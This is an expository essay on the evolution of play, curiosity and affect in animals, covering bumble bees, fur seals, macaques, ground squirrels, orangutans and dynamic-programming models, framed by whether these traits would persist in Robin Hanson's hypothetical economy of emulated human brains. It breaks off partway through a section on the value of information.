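# Why play, curiosity and emotion evolved, and whether they would survive in an economy of emulated brains

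## What play, curiosity and emotion are, and what an emulation economy is

Biologists want to know why play, curiosity and emotion have persisted in so many lineages, even though they use up time and energy and put animals at risk. Economics and philosophy raise a related hypothetical question. Suppose engineers could copy human minds onto computers, and the copies had to compete for work at pay that barely kept them running. Would the copies still play, wonder about things and have moods, or would competition eliminate these traits? In *Play Will Persist*, the economist Robin Hanson expects copied minds to play, because animals and people have nearly always lived close to subsistence and played anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), finds no such assurance in the past, because a disposition that helped our ancestors may be useless under different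 conditions.

Both arguments rest on words that everyday speech uses loosely.

### Play

Most people recognise play when a puppy does it, but it is hard to turn that recognition into a definition that another researcher could apply to a lizard or an octopus. The ethologist Gordon Burghardt (2011), in *Defining and Recognizing Play*, blamed the failure of earlier attempts on their narrow origins: each grew out of one context or one school of psychology. Burghardt offered five criteria instead, and a behaviour has to satisfy every one of them in at least one respect:

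1. The behaviour is not fully functional where it occurs. It brings no food, mate or shelter at the time.
2. It is voluntary, spontaneous or rewarding in itself.
3. It differs in form or timing from the serious behaviour it resembles.
4. The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid, unvarying way.
5. The animal begins it when relaxed, and not when hungry, frightened or otherwise under stress.

Even an insect can meet the criteria for play. In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) gave 45 bumble bees a clear path from their nest to sugar solution and pollen, with small wooden balls that rolled freely on one side of the path and balls stuck to the floor on the other. The balls never yielded food and the bees could walk straight past them, but they kept turning aside to climb onto the loose balls and roll them. Of the 45 bees, 37 continued to do this for at least a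 day after they had first fed. They did not bite the balls or put out their tongues, as they would at a flower, and the males did not try to mate with them.

To check whether rolling was rewarding in itself, the team let another 42 bees spend time in two coloured chambers, only one of which held balls. When the bees later chose between the same chambers, now empty, they tended to pick the colour they had experienced with balls. Single rolls lasted from 0.4 to 31 seconds, so the behaviour was not rigidly repetitive. Stress is an unlikely cause, because the bees had constant access to food and nobody handled them during the trials. Galpayage Dona and colleagues leave open the possibility that laboratory bees roll balls because they have too little else to do. The behaviour would still count as play in that case, but its explanation would change.

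A captive bear pacing its cage repeats a movement that gets it nothing, but the pacing doesn't count as play. It fails the fourth criterion because the bear takes the same number of steps on every round and puts its feet in the same places. It fails the fifth because captive animals develop habits like this under stress.

The first criterion allows for a delayed benefit but does not imply one. A kitten that pounces on a leaf catches no food, but it may become a better hunter months later. Burghardt places cases of play along a range from apparent evolutionary leftovers to behaviour that normal development may require, and holds that only empirical research can show where a given case belongs.

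### Curiosity

Curiosity is a drive to gain information even when it brings no immediate material reward.

A bird can feed at a familiar bush with 6 berries or at a strange bush that is equally likely to hold 10 berries or none. If it knows nothing more, it does best on average at the familiar bush, because the strange one averages only 5. If it could check the strange bush before choosing, it would eat 10 berries half the time and the familiar 6 the other half, for an average of 8. Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected gain from deciding with a piece of information rather than without it, which here is 2 berries. Spending time to find out about options, as the bird does when it checks the bush, is called exploration, and using the best option known so far is called exploitation. An animal with limited time has to trade one off against the other.

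Now suppose the bird has already committed to the strange bush and cannot change its mind. By the same calculation, an early look is worth zero berries. The look would tell the bird what was coming, but this information is non-instrumental, meaning that the bird cannot use it to improve the outcome.

Animals often want such information anyway. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) review a laboratory task built on this situation in *To know or not to know?*. The animal picks one of two options, waits perhaps ten seconds, and then either gets food or does not. One option gives a signal at the start of the wait that shows whether food will come, and the other gives no such signal. The signal has no effect on the food. Humans, monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings all prefer the option with the signal.

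Researchers disagree about whether that preference is curiosity. The animal may want to end its uncertainty, or it may have come to like a signal that often means food. Pigeons, for instance, seem to have little interest in a signal that can bring only bad news. Monkeys that worked at mechanical puzzle boxes day after day for no reward are easier to call curious. Information with no use today may also help with a later decision, a long-term benefit that Ajuwon and colleagues think likely.

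### Affect, emotion and mood

Affect is the general word for states with a positive or negative quality. An emotion is a short affective response to a particular event, such as fear at the sight of a predator. A mood lasts longer, is not about any single event, and biases many decisions.

Animals cannot report how they feel, so *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* (Paul and Mendl, 2025) defines affect through rewards, which an animal will work to get, and punishers, which it will work to escape or avoid. The effort a rat puts into pressing a lever for a food pellet, for example, is a measure of how positive the pellet is. Rewards, signs that a reward is coming and the absence of a punisher produce positive affect, while punishers and missing rewards produce negative affect. Single events cause short, emotion-like states, and the accumulation of good and bad events shifts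 longer, mood-like ones.

Animals reveal their moods in how they respond to ambiguous cues. *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* (St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which an animal meets a cue that might or might not mean a reward. Animals in a negative state tend to respond as if a reward is unlikely, while those in a positive state are more willing to take the chance.

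None of this shows whether the animal consciously feels anything. Paul and Mendl use "feelings" only for conscious experience and argue that an affective state can serve its function without being conscious. In their example, an animal expects both food and danger in the same place, and an anxiety-like state may hold back its first impulse and give it time to find another course of action. Researchers can study how well the state does this, and what an animal without it would lose, without determining whether the animal consciously feels it. Similarly, a copied human mind's moods might help or harm its work whether or not it felt them.

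### The emulation economy

An emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would, and for the same internal reasons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the point with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would recall the memory itself, or report that it had none.

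Hanson has worked out the economic consequences at the greatest length. *The Age of Em* describes scanning a human brain, running a model with the same connections on a fast computer, training it for some job, and copying it a million times. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told the science writer John Horgan that this would take cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. Because the model copies an existing brain, nobody would need to understand how the cells add up to a mind, and the copies would start out with roughly the whole range of human desires, "even when those desires are no longer functional", as Hanson put it. Play, curiosity and mood would be copied too, but how competition would then affect them is an open question.

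The technology is a long way off. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that running a full loop from sensation to movement on an intact wiring map remains a research problem even for a fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain that Zanichelli and colleagues found mapped at the level of single synapses was about one cubic millimetre. Hanson presents the emulation economy as a scenario worth analysing, with a probability of at least one percent, rather than as a firm forecast.

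Copying makes this economy unlike any that has existed. A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, but an emulation of a skilled adult can be copied at once, and Bostrom thinks a population of such copies could double in days or less. As long as a worker earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another, and each extra worker pushes wages down. The process stops when wages approach the running cost, which covers only energy and hardware rental, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*.

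Employers would also be choosy about whom to copy. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson expects most emulations to descend from the few hundred most productive humans and to be near the peak of their working lives. All the copies descended from one scanned person would form a clan, and clans would compete for work. Many copies would last only the few hours needed to finish a task, then end or retire.

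### The argument from cost

Hanson's confidence about play rests on a common evolutionary argument. Suppose only some members of a species inherit a tendency to play. They burn energy and run risks that the others avoid. If play brought no benefit, the others would leave more offspring, and over many generations play would become rare. So when a trait with such drawbacks persists, it probably brought a benefit in the environments where it persisted. *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* makes the stronger claim that selection favours playfulness only if its benefit outweighs its drawbacks. St John Wallis and colleagues reason the same way, noting that play uses energy and exposes wild animals to injury and predators.

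This inference is reasonable, but it can be wrong, and it doesn't show what the benefit was. Hanson concedes that researchers disagree about which of play's proposed functions matter most.

Play might be a by-product of some other trait that selection favoured, in which case the disadvantages of play are among the disadvantages of that trait. St John Wallis and colleagues mention a recent theory of this kind, in which play grew out of exploration for its own sake. If that is right, play's survival depends on whether anything can separate it from such exploration.

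A trait may also work badly outside the setting in which it evolved. In the signal task, pigeons and starlings pick the informative option even when it yields only a fifth as much food as the alternative. Perhaps wild birds can nearly always act on early news of food, so a taste for such news helps them in the wild but not in the experiment. Bostrom makes a similar point about people. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs, but hardly anyone does, because we inherited a desire for sex and children rather than for reproductive success as such. A trait that is common today may therefore have stopped helping reproduction some time ago.

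Even if play has been useful in every environment so far, it might not be useful in a new one. Hanson's own post quotes a survey according to which play evolved independently several times and many groups of animals later reduced or lost it. An economy of copied adults would differ from a savannah or a forest more than most habitats differ from each other, so we need to consider each function of play separately to work out how much of its old benefit would remain.

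### How a trait disappears

When a trait vanishes from view, it matters a good deal how it went.

A trait is suppressed when an animal still has it but does not express it in present conditions. Rodents play less when they are hungry or smell a predator, but play can resume once the stress has passed.

Decay is slower, and happens when a pressure that used to maintain a trait weakens or disappears, which biologists call relaxed selection. Mutations that damage the trait then accumulate, because the individuals that carry them do no worse than the rest. Our distant primate ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C, probably in this way. Their diet contained plenty of it, so a broken gene did them no harm.

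In removal, a trait's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and selection or deliberate editing gets rid of it. Bostrom imagines uploaded minds that stop doing their own arithmetic and buy it from a specialist supplier. Those that keep the skill are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them. Selection can act against an ability even when it goes unused, because simply having it can take resources. Plasticity, the capacity of one organism to develop or behave differently in different conditions, is an example because an animal that can learn has to build and feed the brain tissue for learning even in a year when there is nothing new to learn. Biologists call this a constitutive cost.

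Restoring the old conditions is the simplest way to tell suppression from decay or removal, because only a suppressed behaviour should return within the same individual's lifetime. Telling decay from removal is harder, since it requires showing that individuals without the trait did better than those that kept it.

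## Field observations of what play costs and what it brings

If play had almost no disadvantages for an animal, its survival would need no special explanation. Early estimates suggested this was the case, with kittens using at most 9 percent of their daily energy on play. For a human, that would be about 225 kilocalories, or one chocolate bar. Fieldworkers have since found much larger disadvantages in some wild animals, but they have had more trouble finding the benefits.

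### What play costs

Young animals can play for a large part of the day. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* (Kunz, Falkner and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier fieldwork in which unweaned wild orangutans spent 15 to 45 percent of their time playing alone and 0.5 to 1.5 percent playing with others. An infant orangutan can spare this time more easily than an adult could, because its mother feeds and carries it.

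The best-known figures on predation come from South American fur seals. *Playing on the Edge of the Sea*, by Llamazares-Martín and Palagi, cites a 1991 paper in which Robert Harcourt counted 102 sea lion attacks on young fur seals. The sea lions killed 26 of the seals, 22 of which (85 percent) had been playing in shallow tidal pools.

That percentage doesn't measure the extra risk of play, which also depends on how much time the pups spent playing. If they had spent 85 percent of their time playing in those pools, play would have added no danger. If they had spent 10 percent, a minute of play would have been about fifty times as deadly as a minute of anything else. Some of the danger may also come from the pools rather than from play, since a sea lion can probably reach a pup more easily there than on land.

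Antarctic fur seals on Bird Island face a similar problem. According to *Risk exposure trade-offs in the ontogeny of sexual segregation*, pups have the best opportunities to socialize and play on the open beach and in the water. But on the beach, fighting males trample them, females bite pups that are not their own, and giant petrels and skuas attack them. The tussock grass further up is safer but offers less social contact.

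Players also hurt themselves and each other. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi note that cheetah cubs often show signs of pain after play-fighting, and that the injuries can hamper them for a while. Mallpress and Špinka (2023) add in *The practicality of practice* that absorbed players stop watching for danger and that play can expose them to disease. Play may also harm the players' relatives. The zoologist Tim Caro found that cheetah cubs' play lowered their mothers' hunting success.

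Wild Assamese macaques in Thailand provide the clearest evidence that play can use up energy an animal needs to grow. Berghänel (2016), in *Immature development in wild Assamese macaques (Macaca assamensis)*, followed 17 young monkeys from birth, measured their body size every month from photographs, and combined this with monthly records of the food in the forest. Earlier studies of various animals had found that those that played more also grew faster, but had not allowed for some animals eating more. Once Berghänel took food availability into account, the young that did more locomotor play, such as running and climbing for its own sake, grew more slowly and probably matured later. Even when food was only moderately short, locomotor play accounted for up to half of the variation in growth.

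Seventeen monkeys is a small sample, and the amount of food in the forest is only a rough measure of what each monkey ate. But well-fed monkeys would tend to play more and also grow faster, so errors in estimating food intake would be more likely to hide a slowing effect of play on growth than to create a false one.

### Survival and skill

Biologists most want to know whether playful young live longer or leave more offspring. Robert and Johanna Fagen studied survival among the brown bears of Admiralty Island, Alaska, where Robert Fagen did fieldwork for ten years, according to the National Institute for Play. *The Role of Play in the Social Development of Grey Seal Pups* summarises their result: cubs that played more in their first summer were more likely to survive their first year. Ryan, Kuan and Nunes (2024), in *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile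 ground squirrels*, attribute this to play reducing stress-related deaths, while Mallpress and Špinka consider the mechanism unclear.

Belding's ground squirrels live in high meadows in the western United States. In 2014 Scott Nunes reported that females that had played more as juveniles defended their territories more intensely as mothers and were more likely to wean a litter as one-year-olds.

Patterns like these can arise even if play has no effect on survival. Suppose 50 cubs have plenty of food and play a lot, and 40 of them survive. Another 50 are hungry and play little, and 20 of them survive. An observer who compares the playful cubs with the rest will find survival rates of 80 and 40 percent, and may credit play with a difference that came entirely from food.

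In the wild, it is hard to rule out that poor condition makes young animals both less active and more likely to die. In *Movement patterns and activity levels are shaped by the neonatal environment*, Antarctic fur seal pups that died had been considerably less active than those that survived. Five of them starved and predators killed six, but hunger may have contributed to the predation deaths too, because a starving pup is weak and easier to catch. The pups' inactivity may have been a symptom of the poor condition that killed them.

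Comparing animals in similar condition reduces the problem, and so does checking whether the play came before the supposed benefit. Berghänel checked the order in the macaques by recording when each monkey first performed each of 38 movement skills. Since skilled monkeys might play more simply because they can, Berghänel used the order of events to separate cause from effect, and concluded that locomotor play made the skills appear earlier. When there was more food, males put most of the extra into play and acquired skills faster, while females put it into growth. Acquiring a skill early gives a monkey an evolutionary advantage only if it later survives or breeds better as a result, which takes many more years to observe.

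Ryan and colleagues went further and interfered with play in the wild. Belding's ground squirrels suit such an experiment because they play mostly in the two weeks after they first come above ground, nearly always with littermates. The team randomly assigned 21 litters to three groups. In one group, whenever squirrels started playing, an observer walked towards them until they stopped. In another, the observer walked through the area every five minutes but waited for any play to finish first. The team left the third group alone.

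To measure caution, a person walked towards each squirrel from about 20 metres away, dropping flags to mark where they were when the squirrel noticed them and when it fled. The team did this at the start and end of the two weeks. By the end, all three groups fled from further away, as one would expect of young animals learning about predators. But among the 115 squirrels that completed the study, this increase was smaller in those whose play the observer had interrupted. The distance at which they noticed the person showed the same tendency, but the difference was not statistically significant.

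This is better evidence than a correlation, because the litters that lost play were chosen at random. But the treatment and the test both involved a person walking towards a squirrel, so the interrupted group may have been less cautious because they had learned that approaching people are harmless, not because they lacked practice. The walks through the second group's area were meant to control for this, but Ryan and colleagues describe them as relatively infrequent and mild. They also did not test whether the less cautious squirrels were more likely to die.

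### Studies that found no benefit

Lynda Sharpe repeatedly looked for benefits of play in wild meerkats, which live in cooperative groups and play a great deal, and failed to find them. If play-fighting is practice for fighting, frequent players should win more of their later contests, but Sharpe found no such effect, according to *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* (Weller, Turner and colleagues, 2020). Sharpe tested for social benefits in two further papers, both from 2005, and found that play did not make groups more cohesive and that how often meerkats played did not affect which companions they later left the group with.

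Kittens play with objects much as cats hunt mice, which makes them a good test of the practice theory. Caro tested whether this play made domestic kittens better predators, and Mallpress and Špinka list the work with Sharpe's among the studies that found no effect. In *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*, the captive otters that juggled most were no faster at getting meat out of tennis balls and toy bricks. In domestic pigs, Weller and colleagues report that early play-fighting was associated with more victories for females and fewer for males.

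These results are evidence against a large, general benefit of play, but weaker evidence against a small one, and a small one might be enough. If play killed one cub in a hundred, making the surviving cubs just over 1 percent more successful at surviving and breeding would offset those deaths. A researcher would need tens of thousands of animals in each group to reliably distinguish a survival rate of 61 percent from one of 60 percent, far more than any field study of play has included.

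Small samples also make the positive results less reliable. The otter study mentions as many as 30 hypotheses about play, many of which predict several benefits. If researchers test many possible benefits on a few dozen animals at a time, some will find one by chance, and positive findings are easier to publish than null ones. A claim that play helps a particular species should therefore rest on more than one kind of evidence. The macaque evidence comes closest to this, because one study found both a measurable cost and a gain in skill that followed the play.

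### What play might be for

Karl Groos proposed in the 1890s that play is practice, after noticing that it often resembles fighting, hunting or escape. A modern version, the motor training hypothesis, adds a physical mechanism. Weller and colleagues explain that during a sensitive period early in life, play may influence the development of muscle fibres and of connections in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. If so, an animal should play most while these tissues are still forming.

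Wild orangutans partly fit this idea. Kunz and colleagues analysed 1,037 days on which observers followed a young orangutan from its morning nest to its evening nest, at Suaq on Sumatra and Tuanan on Borneo. Solitary play was most common in the first four years and had almost stopped by weaning at six or seven. Playful swinging and twirling declined at about the age when the young began to travel by themselves. Play with objects lasted longer at Suaq, where orangutans use sticks as tools, than at Tuanan, where they don't, but the difference was modest. Young orangutans master tools at eight or later, well after they have mostly given up object play, so such play is at best an early step towards tool use.

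Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff suggested in 2001 that animals use play to train for the unexpected. On this view, a young animal that spins, somersaults or lets a weaker partner get on top deliberately gives up some control, and so learns to recover its balance and stay calm while mistakes do little harm. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi point out that a somersaulting sea lion puts its head at odd angles and limits what it can sense, and seems to find this rewarding. Such behaviour makes more sense as preparation for accidents than as rehearsal of a specific skill.

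The hypothesis is hard to test because almost any improvement in coping could count in its favour. Some work on ground squirrels is at least compatible with it. *Juvenile social play predicts docility in Belding's ground squirrels* (Hurst-Hopf, Monroy Montemayor and colleagues, 2023) linked play to how young squirrels respond to handling. Ryan and colleagues summarise the result as a shift from passive to active responses among the more playful squirrels, and cite another study in which playful squirrels explored unfamiliar places more. Both findings are correlations, so the objection about healthy, well-fed young applies to them too.

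Play may also create bonds, reduce tension, or let animals find out how strong their rivals are without a real fight. Yellow-bellied marmots that came out on top in play tended to hold higher rank later. Play may have helped to settle their ranks, or stronger marmots may simply have done better at both. From the age of four, orangutans hardly played with their mothers any more and turned to other partners. Young males, which will eventually leave home, played more than females did with weaned youngsters and with males that had not yet developed the cheek pads of full adulthood. This pattern would make sense if play prepared them for adult company, but Sharpe's meerkats show that measurements may not support a plausible social function.

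Play might also lead to innovation. An animal that keeps doing odd things with sticks may eventually do something useful with one, and others may copy it. Kunz and colleagues note that species with larger brains generally play more and in more complex ways. That is consistent with the idea, but animals with larger brains also have more to practise and more social life to manage. Better evidence would be a record of animals that made discoveries while playing, and of whether those discoveries helped them survive or breed.

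These functions overlap. Mallpress and Špinka argue that even many of the supposed social benefits are practice for adult social life. They also allow that one species may have separate kinds of play that train separate abilities, and *Play in Elephants* calls the search for a single function fruitless. Evidence that chasing improves a monkey's climbing therefore doesn't show that wrestling or rolling a stone is also useful.

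### Which animals play

Biologists have observed play in distantly related animals, including the bumble bees that roll balls, octopuses, frogs, reptiles and birds. *Salmonid Jumping and Playing* describes play as well documented in fishes. Most of the well-studied cases are mammals, and *Human Consciousness* says that predators, primates, sea mammals and the horse family play distinctly more than other groups. Some of this pattern may reflect where people have looked, because play is easier to notice in a wrestling puppy than in a fish.

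Closely related species can differ a good deal in how much they play. Young Japanese macaques, which grow up under strict hierarchies and protective mothers, play less than young Tonkean macaques, whose society is more tolerant. Adult bonobos often play, whereas adult gorillas seldom do. According to the survey that Hanson quotes, many groups reduced or lost play over evolutionary time. By comparing living species, biologists can infer that an ancestor played and its descendants stopped, but they can't easily tell whether selection stopped maintaining play or acted against it.

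Burghardt's surplus resource theory holds that animals play when they have resources left over from staying alive, which could explain why play is widespread but patchy. According to Mallpress and Špinka, Burghardt suggested that play is widespread in young mammals because milk gives them a reliable supply of energy and nutrients. A young fish or lizard usually has to feed itself from the start. On this theory, play need not have had a function when it first appeared, though it could have gained one later through selection. A lineage that lost its surplus, perhaps because parents began to care for their young for a shorter time, might also stop playing.

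The theory fits the orangutans, whose solitary play nearly disappears at the age when their mothers stop providing milk. The macaques are a problem for a stricter version of it, in which animals play only with energy left over after growth, because Berghänel found that play reduces young macaques' growth. The broader theory could still be right about how play began. Surplus energy may have first made play possible, and animals that came to benefit from play may then have started to use energy for it that they needed elsewhere.

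Adults provide another test, because they have to feed themselves. Most mammals play less as they grow up, as we would expect if play is practice for skills they now have, or if they can no longer spare the time or energy. But wild African elephants play into their 40s and 50s, as Lee and Moss (2014) report in *African Elephant Play, Competence and Social Complexity*. Also, some adults that seem to have outgrown play are just too busy for it.

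### When food runs short

In the summer of 2017, researchers in Kibale National Park in Uganda saw adult chimpanzees playing every day, sometimes for hours, instead of the usual once every week or two. Adults even pushed youngsters aside to play with each other. That season's crop of a favourite, calorie-rich fruit was unusually large. In *Playing with the kids is important work for chimpanzee mothers*, Machanda and Sabbi describe how they then went through nearly 4,000 observations of adult play from ten years of records and found that adults played a lot in months when they ate plenty of ripe fruit, and almost stopped when fruit became scarce.

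Chimpanzees live for decades, so the adults that stopped playing in lean months must largely have been the same ones that played in good months. Their play was only suppressed temporarily, though the records are less clear about why. Hungry adults may have lacked energy or spent their time looking for food. They may also have had fewer playmates, because chimpanzees split into smaller parties when fruit is scarce.

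Mothers kept playing with their infants when other adults had stopped, even though they had milk to produce and less to eat. Machanda and Sabbi take this as a sign of how much the young need play. In a small party, a mother may be her infant's only playmate. The young of most monkeys can play with each other all day, and observers have rarely seen monkey mothers join in.

At Tuanan, by contrast, orangutan mothers played less with their young when fewer trees bore fruit, and social play in general declined too. This was partly because mothers met other orangutans less often, but orangutans were also less likely to play when they were together. The decline amounted to a few minutes a day at most. Solitary play did not vary with the fruit supply, perhaps because milk protected the young from the shortage.

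At Suaq, social play did not fall when there was less fruit, but food was rarely as scarce there as at Tuanan, on Borneo. In Suaq's worst month, about 3.4 percent of trees bore fruit, close to the figure for an ordinary month at Tuanan. In Tuanan's worst month, 0.1 percent of trees bore fruit.

Social play at Tuanan never stopped completely, even during long periods with very little fruit. Kunz and colleagues infer that a little play does more good than harm in hard times. They may be right, but we would see the same thing if young orangutans simply had an urge to play that hunger could not fully suppress. Selection would remove such an urge only if lean periods were common enough, and play harmful enough, to make a difference.

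The young macaques in Thailand also kept playing in seasons with less food, according to Pod Academy's *Play linked to sluggish growth in infant monkeys*, although Berghänel found that the shortage limited how much time they spent on it. Older black bears behave more like adult chimpanzees. The North American Bear Center's *Why Do Bears Play?* describes adolescents from different litters that roam and wrestle together where food is very abundant and separate when it becomes scarce.

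Hunger does not suppress play in every species. Captive otters juggle stones more before a meal than after it, which may be misdirected foraging. *Adult polar bear behaviour* (Bissonnette, 2020) describes adult bears in Western Hudson Bay playing with each other in the middle of a fast. Without sea ice from which to hunt seals, the bears live on stored fat and have little food to search for, so play may use up some fat but lose them hardly any food. A chimpanzee that plays in a lean month, by contrast, gives up time it could have spent searching for fruit.

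## Mathematical models of when play and exploration pay

Field studies have trouble detecting a benefit of play that is small or arrives years later. Mathematical models can show how large the benefit would have to be, and in what circumstances, for an animal to do better by playing than by eating or resting. They can't establish that the benefit exists, because they assume it. Similar models show when exploring and learning are worth the time they take.

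### Foraging, playing or resting

Mallpress and Špinka modelled a young mammal from when it can move about by itself until it can breed, dividing this period into 200 steps. At each step, the animal can use the time left over after basic feeding, sleep and grooming to forage for extra food, play or rest. The animal's state consists of its stored energy, its skill at some task and the number of steps remaining. To breed, it must survive all 200 steps and finish with at least 150 units of energy. At each of the first 50 steps, a parent provides 3 units with a probability of 0.7.

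These are the default values for the three activities:

| Activity | Energy cost | Energy gain | Risk of death from predators | Chance of gaining a point of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forage | 2 | 5, with probability 0.7 | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| Play | 3 | none | 0.0002 | 0.5 |
| Rest | 1 | none | 0.0001 | none |

Foraging brings in a net average of 1.5 units of energy per step, whereas play uses up 3. Foraging is also better training. The only advantage of play is that predators are ten times less likely to kill the animal while it plays. Mallpress and Špinka assume this because an animal can choose a safe time and place to play, but has to look for food where the food is.

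The model uses stochastic dynamic programming to find the best choice in every situation, starting at the deadline and working backwards. On the last step, an animal with 155 units of energy should rest, because it will have enough to breed whatever it does, and resting is safest. An animal with 147 units has to forage, because only a successful search, which adds 3 units after costs, can bring it up to the 150 it needs to breed. Its chance of breeding is therefore the chance that the search succeeds, about 0.7. One step earlier, an animal with 144 units would need two successful searches in a row, so its chance is about 0.49. The computer uses the values for every combination of energy and skill at one step to find the best choices at the step before, and so on back to the start. Play can be the best choice early on because the animal will have more skill for all the steps that follow.

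Mallpress and Špinka ran the model for three kinds of skill: avoiding predators, catching food and breeding.

The antipredator version of the model is meant for grazing animals such as gazelles. A complete novice that forages has a 0.005 risk of death per step, and this risk falls steadily with skill until foraging is as safe as play. In a simulated population that always made the best choice, the young spent all their free time playing for as long as their parents fed them. Play then fell steeply, but some animals kept playing until about step 150.

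Arithmetic with the default values shows why. A novice that foraged for the first 50 steps would gain about 40 points of skill out of 100, but predators would have about an 18 percent chance of killing it in that time. If it played instead, it would gain only 25 points, but its risk of death would be about 1 percent. The player would have less energy at weaning, but it would have 150 steps left to make up the difference and would be safer while doing so.

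The best choice also depended on how much energy the animal had. An animal close to starving had to forage despite the danger, since its parent might fail to bring food several times in a row. One with very large reserves did best to rest, because it would have had to forage more to replace the energy it used in play.

Mallpress and Špinka then changed the default values one at a time and checked whether play still took up at least 5 percent of the animal's free time. In the antipredator version, it did only if foraging was at least six times as deadly for a novice as play. They consider a difference of this size plausible, but it won't hold for every species. Most of the fur seal pups that sea lions caught in tidal pools were playing at the time, so play may have been one of the more dangerous things they did.

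The foraging version suits predators such as cats, which have to learn to catch their food. A novice succeeds on 10 percent of its attempts and an expert on 90 percent. About 40 percent of the simulated animals were playing at any time during the first 30 steps, and almost none played after weaning. A novice gives up little by playing, because it so rarely succeeds that hunting uses more energy than it brings in. Hunting yields an energy surplus once the animal succeeds on more than 40 percent of attempts, which takes about 38 points of skill. From then on, hunting both feeds the animal and trains it better than play does. Animals that had already reached half the maximum skill therefore did best if they never played.

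In this version, play fell below 5 percent of free time if novices succeeded more than 10 percent of the time, if play used more than 3 units of energy, or if its chance of improving skill was below 0.5. All three limits are the default values, so a small change in the wrong direction would make play a poor choice. Play also required a parent that fed the young for at least 10 steps. If real kittens are in a similar position, practice might give them only a slight advantage, and it would be unsurprising that Caro could not detect one.

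In the breeding version, skill raises the animal's chance of reproducing at the deadline from 10 to 90 percent. Mallpress and Špinka first considered animals like rats, which forage alone and so don't learn from foraging how to court a mate or fight a rival. At least 20 percent of these animals were playing at every step, and about 60 percent as they approached maturity. Play persisted even when only one bout in a hundred improved the animal's skill, when it used 14 units of energy, or when full skill raised the chance of breeding only from 75 to 90 percent. Mallpress and Špinka find this result less compelling than the others, since an animal will obviously play if nothing else can teach it to breed. Still, it shows that the most important condition is whether the animal can get the same training from something it has to do anyway.

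Mallpress and Špinka also ran the breeding version with animals like wolves, which learn social skills faster from hunting together than from play. These animals still played, but only from about step 25, and they played more as their energy reserves grew. Once they had enough energy, play was a safer way to gain the remaining skill. Play became very rare in a version where extra energy always improved an animal's prospects, because the animals never reached a point at which they had enough.

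How much an animal plays also depends on its initial skill. In the antipredator version, play kept its 5 percent share for animals that began with up to 85 points of skill. In the cooperative hunting version the limit was 40 points, and in the foraging version only complete novices played that much. An emulation copied from an experienced adult would resemble an animal that starts with high skill, unless its work required something the adult had never learned.

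A larger gap in the model, as Mallpress and Špinka point out, is that the middle activity need not be play. It could be a drill in which the animal repeats one useful movement until it gets it right, which would usually teach that movement faster. They suggest that animals might play anyway because play trains them for the unexpected, exercises several abilities together, or leads them to solutions for rare problems that no drill would cover. These reasons all depend on the task being varied, and Mallpress and Špinka allow that drill may be better for highly repetitive tasks.

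### Play in a population

In Mallpress and Špinka's model, nothing the animal does affects other animals. When animals share a food supply, play can spread even if it doesn't directly benefit the player. Auerbach and Kanarek (2015), in *To play or not to play?*, simulated a population whose food ran down over each generation's lifetime and was plentiful again for the next. Ordinary animals foraged when their energy was low and otherwise rested. A mutant strategy sometimes played instead of resting, which used energy, increased the risk of death and brought no direct benefit. The players still took over the population, although each spent only a little of its time playing.

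This is because players had to eat more, which left less food for the others. Suppose this reduces a player's offspring from 10 to 9, but a non-player's from 10 to 8. Both are worse off than in a population without play, but the players' share of the population grows. Biologists call such behaviour spiteful, because the animal harms itself while harming others more.

When Auerbach and Kanarek made play improve foraging skill, play spread faster and took up more time. But the population of players eventually collapsed, and play disappeared.

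The argument that play must have been beneficial because it persisted despite its drawbacks therefore has at least one exception. The exception applies only when competitors draw on the same limited supply, and nobody has shown that play in any real species began this way. But it means a population can keep a habit that makes every member worse off or lose one that makes each member more capable.

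Social play raises a different difficulty, because the first animal to play has nobody to play with. Durand and Schank (2015), in *The evolution of social play by learning to cooperate*, gave some simulated animals a gene for play. If two young carriers met and played, they learned to cooperate. As adults, all the animals played the stag hunt. In this game, two hunters who cooperate can bring down a stag, but a hunter who tries to cooperate with an unwilling partner does worse than one who hunts small game alone. Learning to cooperate is therefore a handicap when few others have learned it. Durand and Schank found that play could evolve if the animals formed small groups, where the few who had learned to cooperate were more likely to meet each other.

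*Toward a Theory of the Evolution of Fair Play* (Schank, Burghardt and Pellis, 2018) extended this approach to sharing. In its simulation, young animals that completed five bouts of fair play grew up to pool their food with others that had done the same. Pooling did not increase the average amount of food an animal got. In one setting, every adult had an 8.75 percent chance per step of finding 40 units of food, so it averaged 3.5 units per step whether it shared or not.

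But sharing made food intake steadier, which mattered because the animals had to wait between births. With a wait of 15 steps, a sharer collected about 52 units on average before it could breed again, and it needed about 50. An animal that kept its own food needed two finds during the wait, and it had a less than 40 percent chance of making them. With this wait, 76 percent of the population carried the play gene even when play killed 10 percent of the young. Without the wait, or with food that came in small, regular amounts, play had much less of an advantage. So the benefits to adult social life can outweigh the harm from even a dangerous form of play, but only if adults have something to gain from each other that they could not learn to get more safely.

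### What a piece of information is worth

An animal that explores also gives up something now for a later benefit, but in this case the benefit is easier to calculate. Being able to check the strange bush first gained the bird an average of 2 berries, but that figure assumes the bush was equally likely to hold 10 berries or none.

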